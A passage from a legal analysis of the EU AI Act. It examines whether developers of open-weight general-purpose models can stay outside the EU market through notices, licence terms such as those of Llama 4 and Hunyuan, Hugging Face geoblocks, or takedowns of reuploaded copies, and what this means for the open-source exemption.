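It is less clear whether the company monetises the model. Under the GPAI Guidelines it probably does not, because hosted access is optional and anyone can use the weights without it. Under Recital 103, however, monetisation includes services related to a component, including those provided through a software platform, and hosted access fits that description well. The company can expect the Commission to follow its own guidelines, but it can't be sure a court would agree. If it removed the weights from the repository and offered the model only through its paid site, it would lose the exemption under either interpretation.

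## Whether a notice, licence term or geoblock keeps a release out

A developer that doesn't want the AI Act's duties can try to keep its model off the EU market by telling Europeans not to use it, refusing them a licence or blocking their downloads. The only official text on such exclusions is a short passage in the GPAI Guidelines, and that passage deals with a different situation from a public upload.

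### What the Commission accepts as an exclusion

Under section 3.1.3 of the European Commission's Guidelines, if a developer first supplies its model to another company outside the EU, and that company then sells a system built on the model in the EU, the developer normally becomes the model's provider at that point.

A developer can avoid being treated as the model's provider by excluding the model's distribution and use on the Union market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover building the model into systems meant for the EU. If another company builds it into such a system anyway, that company becomes the provider of the model as well as the system.

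Suppose the US company supplies its model to a Canadian firm under a contract that forbids any use or distribution in the EU, including inside a product. The Canadian firm sells a chatbot based on the model in Spain anyway. In the Commission's view, the Canadian firm must then publish a summary of the training content, although it may know almost nothing about the training. When a company becomes a provider by modifying a model, the Commission limits that company's duties to the modification, but it sets no similar limit for a company in the Canadian firm's position.

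This result is hard to reconcile with Article 3(3), under which a provider develops a model or has one developed. The Canadian firm did neither, so a court could hold that it is not the provider. The US company could argue that it isn't the provider either, because it never supplied the model for the EU.

### Whether the passage covers a public upload

The passage applies when a model is first supplied outside the EU, but users inside and outside the EU gain access to a worldwide upload at the same time. If the upload is itself a supply on the EU market, the US company is the provider under the ordinary definition, and the passage does not apply.

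The exclusion arguably still applies. In a footnote, the European Commission links it to Article 3(10), which covers supply "for distribution or use on the Union market". A developer that rules out both distribution and use on that market can argue that it has made no such supply, whoever receives the model. The Blue Guide supports this argument because it focuses on where the supplier intends the product to be used.

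The passage's purpose is a reason not to apply it to public uploads. The Commission wants all general-purpose models used in the EU to comply. If the US company's exclusion is effective against the Canadian firm, the Canadian firm takes over the duties. But if someone in Lyon downloads the weights and runs them at home, there is no system builder to take over those duties. An exclusion clause is therefore useful evidence of which market a developer is supplying, but under the Guidelines it may not be enough to keep a public upload from counting as placed on the EU market.

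Law firms often give the advice in more general terms. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider?* (2025) recommends that US providers who want to stay outside the AI Act specifically exclude use in the EU in their contracts. This assumes the developer has a contract with an identifiable customer, and that only this customer might bring the model into the EU. Weil's example is a non-EU developer that supplies an organisation building an AI system. The firm separately lists uploading a model to a public repository, for direct download on the EU market, as a way to place it on the market.

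A contract that excludes only "use" may also be too narrow, since the Commission's wording includes distribution and integration. No exclusion will help if the company already sells API access to the same model in the EU.

### A notice with the download left open

Suppose the US company writes "not for EU users" on its download page but lets anyone download the weights. The notice has some value as evidence. In *L'Oréal v eBay*, the Court of Justice gave weight to a seller's statement of where it would send its goods, so a seller's statement that it will not supply the EU should count too.

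The company's conduct, however, suggests that it does supply the EU. A shop that announces it doesn't deliver to the EU but then ships a toaster to Lyon can't rely on the announcement. Similarly, the repository sends the weights to anyone in Lyon who requests them. The company could reply that, unlike the shop, it never saw the order, but it chose to leave the download open.

The wording of a notice or licence term also matters. A statement that the developer has not checked whether the model complies with EU law warns users but does not exclude the EU. "Not for EU users" leaves unclear whether a Canadian firm may sell a product containing the model in Spain.

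A notice will probably change the outcome only in close cases. If a company has no other connection with the EU, its release is probably outside the EU market on the narrow reading, even without a notice. If the company publishes German documentation and advertises a customer in Frankfurt, a court is unlikely to believe the notice. On the broad reading, the open download is enough to place the model on the market, regardless of any notice.

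### Licence terms

A licence term has more legal effect than a notice because it withholds permission to use the model. Two well-known licences withhold that permission in very different ways.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) denies individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there the licence rights to multimodal models, which handle more than one type of data, such as text and images. The restriction does not apply to end users of a product or service that contains such a model.

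Tencent's (2025) licence for its image generator Hunyuan Image 3.0 limits all rights to a territory that excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Licensees may not distribute the model, or use it or its outputs, outside that territory.

| | Llama 4 | Hunyuan Image 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Multimodal models only | The whole release |
| Basis of the exclusion | Where the person or company is based | Where the use or distribution takes place |
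| A US company runs the model at its Paris branch | Permitted | Prohibited |
| A US company offers EU customers a product containing the model | Permitted | Prohibited |
| Someone uses the model's output in the EU | Not restricted by the EU clause | Prohibited |

The Llama 4 clause is not a full exclusion in the Commission's sense, because it allows companies outside the EU to build the model into products for Europeans. If a US company does so, Meta would probably be the model's provider under the Guidelines. Meta's original plan in 2024 was stricter. According to *Meta restricts multimodal models in the European Union due to privacy concerns*, the plan would have stopped companies outside the EU from delivering products based on the multimodal models to EU customers. The article linked the decision to a dispute over training on users' public posts, which data-protection authorities in 11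 member states had objected to.

The Hunyuan licence comes much closer to what the Commission requires. It covers use and distribution in terms broad enough to include a product sold in the EU or a service offered to EU users from servers abroad. But a licence does not prevent anyone from downloading a file. In *Hunyuan License?*, a thread on a forum for the image and video tool ComfyUI, an EU resident called Arunderan noted that the tool offered a Hunyuan model by default although the licence excluded the EU, and asked whether people there could use the model and publish videos made with it.

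Tencent has since dropped the restriction for its main language model. It published the weights of an early version in April 2026 under its own community licence (Tencent, *Hy3 preview*). It released the full version on 6 July under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence (Willison 2026, *tencent/Hy3*), and announced that developers worldwide could download and use it (Tencent 2026). On the discussion page for Tencent's *Hy3*, a user in the EU thanked the company for "removing the EU license blocks".

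Tencent therefore cannot use a licence term to argue that it kept Hy3 out of the EU. The change may affect the early version too. Tencent says the full version came from more post-training, the stage after pre-training that refines a model's behaviour. If both versions come from the same pre-training run, the Commission would treat them as one model, and releasing either one worldwide would place that model on the EU market.

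Licence terms can change between releases, so each licence needs to be read separately, including the one for Hy4, a newer flagship model. Tencent released Hy4's weights on 20 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026).

### Geoblocks

A geoblock prevents the download itself. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that a developer can set one up by first "gating" the model, which requires users to log in and share their username and email address before they can get the files. An additional setting then blocks users whose IP address is in the EU. This setting has no effect on a model without a gate.

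SeanYoungxh added the geoblocking setting to the page of Tencent's Hunyuan3D-2 model. The setting alone does not show that the repository blocked anyone, because the block also depends on the access gate. If EU users could already download the weights, and this amounted to placing the model on the market, a later block cannot undo it.

The block must also cover every place where the developer publishes the weights. In the Hunyuan Image 3.0 licence, Tencent lists pages on GitHub, Hugging Face, ModelScope and GitCode. Blocking EU users on one of these sites would achieve little if they could still download the same files from another.

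Users can get around an IP block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to connect from another country. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this workaround in *Anne Frank Fonds v Anne Frank Stichting* (2026), a copyright case. Some of Anne Frank's manuscripts are under copyright in the Netherlands until 2037 but in the public domain in Belgium. A Belgian-registered association put a scholarly edition online for free and blocked visitors from countries where copyright still applied. The copyright holder sued, and the Dutch Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the association had communicated the work to the public in the Netherlands, given that visitors there could use a VPN to get past the block.

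The Court held that it had not, as long as the block was "state of the art", which the Dutch court has to check. A block can be effective even if people can get around it. The Court reasoned that otherwise Dutch copyright would in effect restrict free access in countries where the work is in the public domain.

The association's website also asked visitors to declare that they were in a permitted country. The Court found this ineffective because it depended entirely on visitors' honesty. The same objection applies to the country menu that developers can add to a gated model on Hugging Face, and more strongly to a notice that users can ignore without clicking anything.

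### How far the copyright ruling carries over

The commentary *State-of-the-Art Geo-Blocking is Good Enough, Even if VPNs Enable Circumvention* says the ruling preserves the significance of geoblocking "for copyright law purposes". The Court relied on the EU copyright directive's concept of an effective technological measure, which the AI Act does not contain.

The reasoning should still help developers. Under the ruling, someone who publishes a protected work on an open website gives all internet users access unless effective measures restrict it. The Blue Guide is more lenient, because accessibility alone does not place a product on the market. A block that satisfies the stricter copyright rule should therefore satisfy the Blue Guide too. The block should also help on the broad reading of the Commission's repository example, since the files are no longer open to ordinary EU users.

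The comparison also creates a risk for developers who do not use a geoblock. The Court of Justice of the European Union treated effective technical measures as showing that the publisher intended to limit its audience. The Commission could argue that a developer who leaves a worldwide download open intends to supply everyone, including Europeans. That argument would bring the copyright rule into product law and largely defeat the principle that accessibility from the EU is not enough, so a court has good reason to be cautious about accepting it.

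Some differences could lead a court to demand more from a developer than from the association. The AI Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a single download of a dangerous model could do serious harm. In the copyright case, the Court did not require a login because that would have hindered free access in countries where the work was in the public domain. On Hugging Face, the EU block already requires a login, so a court might ask why the developer did not also use the information in users' accounts.

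A geoblock works best together with a licence term that excludes the EU. Hugging Face's example combines an EU block with the MIT licence, which lets anyone redistribute the files. A user in Canada could legally upload a copy that is open to the whole EU, and a Canadian firm could build the model into a product for Spain without breaching the licence. It would be hard to call this combination a clear and unequivocal exclusion of distribution in the EU.

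### What an exclusion costs

If an exclusion fails, the developer probably also loses the open-source exemption. Under section 4.2.1 of the GPAI Guidelines, a licence qualifies only if it grants the rights to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission understands access as the right of "anyone interested" to obtain the model freely. A licence that withholds these rights from everyone in the EU does not qualify.

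The Commission allows some restrictions, such as user verification, but it gives country of origin as an example of unfair discrimination. A licence may also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. Avoiding EU regulation is not a safety reason, and a ban on all EU use also covers applications that pose no such risk.

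A developer that combines an MIT licence with a geoblock has a better argument, because the licence grants all the required rights and the geoblock restricts only downloads from the developer. But the weights must also be publicly available, and the Commission could decide they are not if it counts Europeans as part of the public. The login is also a problem, because asking users for personal data can count as monetisation.

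For the US company, whose model is below the systemic-risk threshold, an EU exclusion could add much more compliance work than it saves. If the company uses an ordinary open licence and does not monetise the model, it needs at most a copyright policy and a training summary. If it excludes the EU and the exclusion works, it has no duties under Chapter V. If the exclusion fails, it also needs two sets of documentation and an authorised representative in the EU.

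Other developers lose less by excluding the EU, because they would not qualify for the open-source exemption anyway. The Hunyuan Image 3.0 licence would fail the Commission's test even without its territorial limit, because it requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users to request a separate licence. Developers of models with systemic risk cannot use the exemption. They also have the most duties to avoid, and so the strongest reason to try excluding the EU.

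### When someone else uploads the weights

Copies on other sites are a bigger problem for exclusions than VPNs, because one person who gets the file can offer it to everyone. In the forum thread *Hugging Face Gated Community*, a user reported that a request for a Llama 3.2 model had been refused at Meta's repository, and someone replied by pointing to ungated copies that other people had uploaded. A geoblock on the original page doesn't apply to such copies, but a licence can be included with them. For example, a separate code server hosts the licence for Hunyuan 3D 2.1, in which Tencent (2025) excludes the EU.

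Suppose the US company adopts a licence like Tencent's and blocks EU users on every site where it publishes the weights. Someone in Canada downloads them and uploads an identical copy to an open page, and people in the EU start using it. Nobody has built an AI system, so the Guidelines' rule that makes the system builder the provider does not apply.

The US company has a strong argument that it is not the provider, since it made no supply for the EU and took reasonable steps to prevent one. *Anne Frank* supports this by analogy, because the Court did not require a measure that nobody could get around. The argument would weaken if the company knew about a popular open copy and did nothing for months. The Commission could then question whether the exclusion was unequivocal. A company that wants to rely on its exclusion should therefore ask repositories to remove such copies and keep a record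 of the requests.

The person who uploaded the copy does not fit the definition of a provider either, because they neither developed the model nor had it developed. Renaming the copy would not change that, and converting the files to a smaller format would not either, since this normally takes far less than a third of the original training computation. The upload may also not be a commercial activity.

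The repository is even less likely to be the provider, since the European Commission does not treat the host as the provider even when the developer uploads the model there.

Under the current text, the copied weights may have no provider until a company builds them into a system for the EU, which may never happen if people only download the copy and run it themselves. The Commission could try to treat the uploader like such a company, on the grounds that every model used in the EU should comply. But the uploader usually cannot describe the training data or document how the model was made, and the Commission cannot extend the binding definition of a provider through guidelines.
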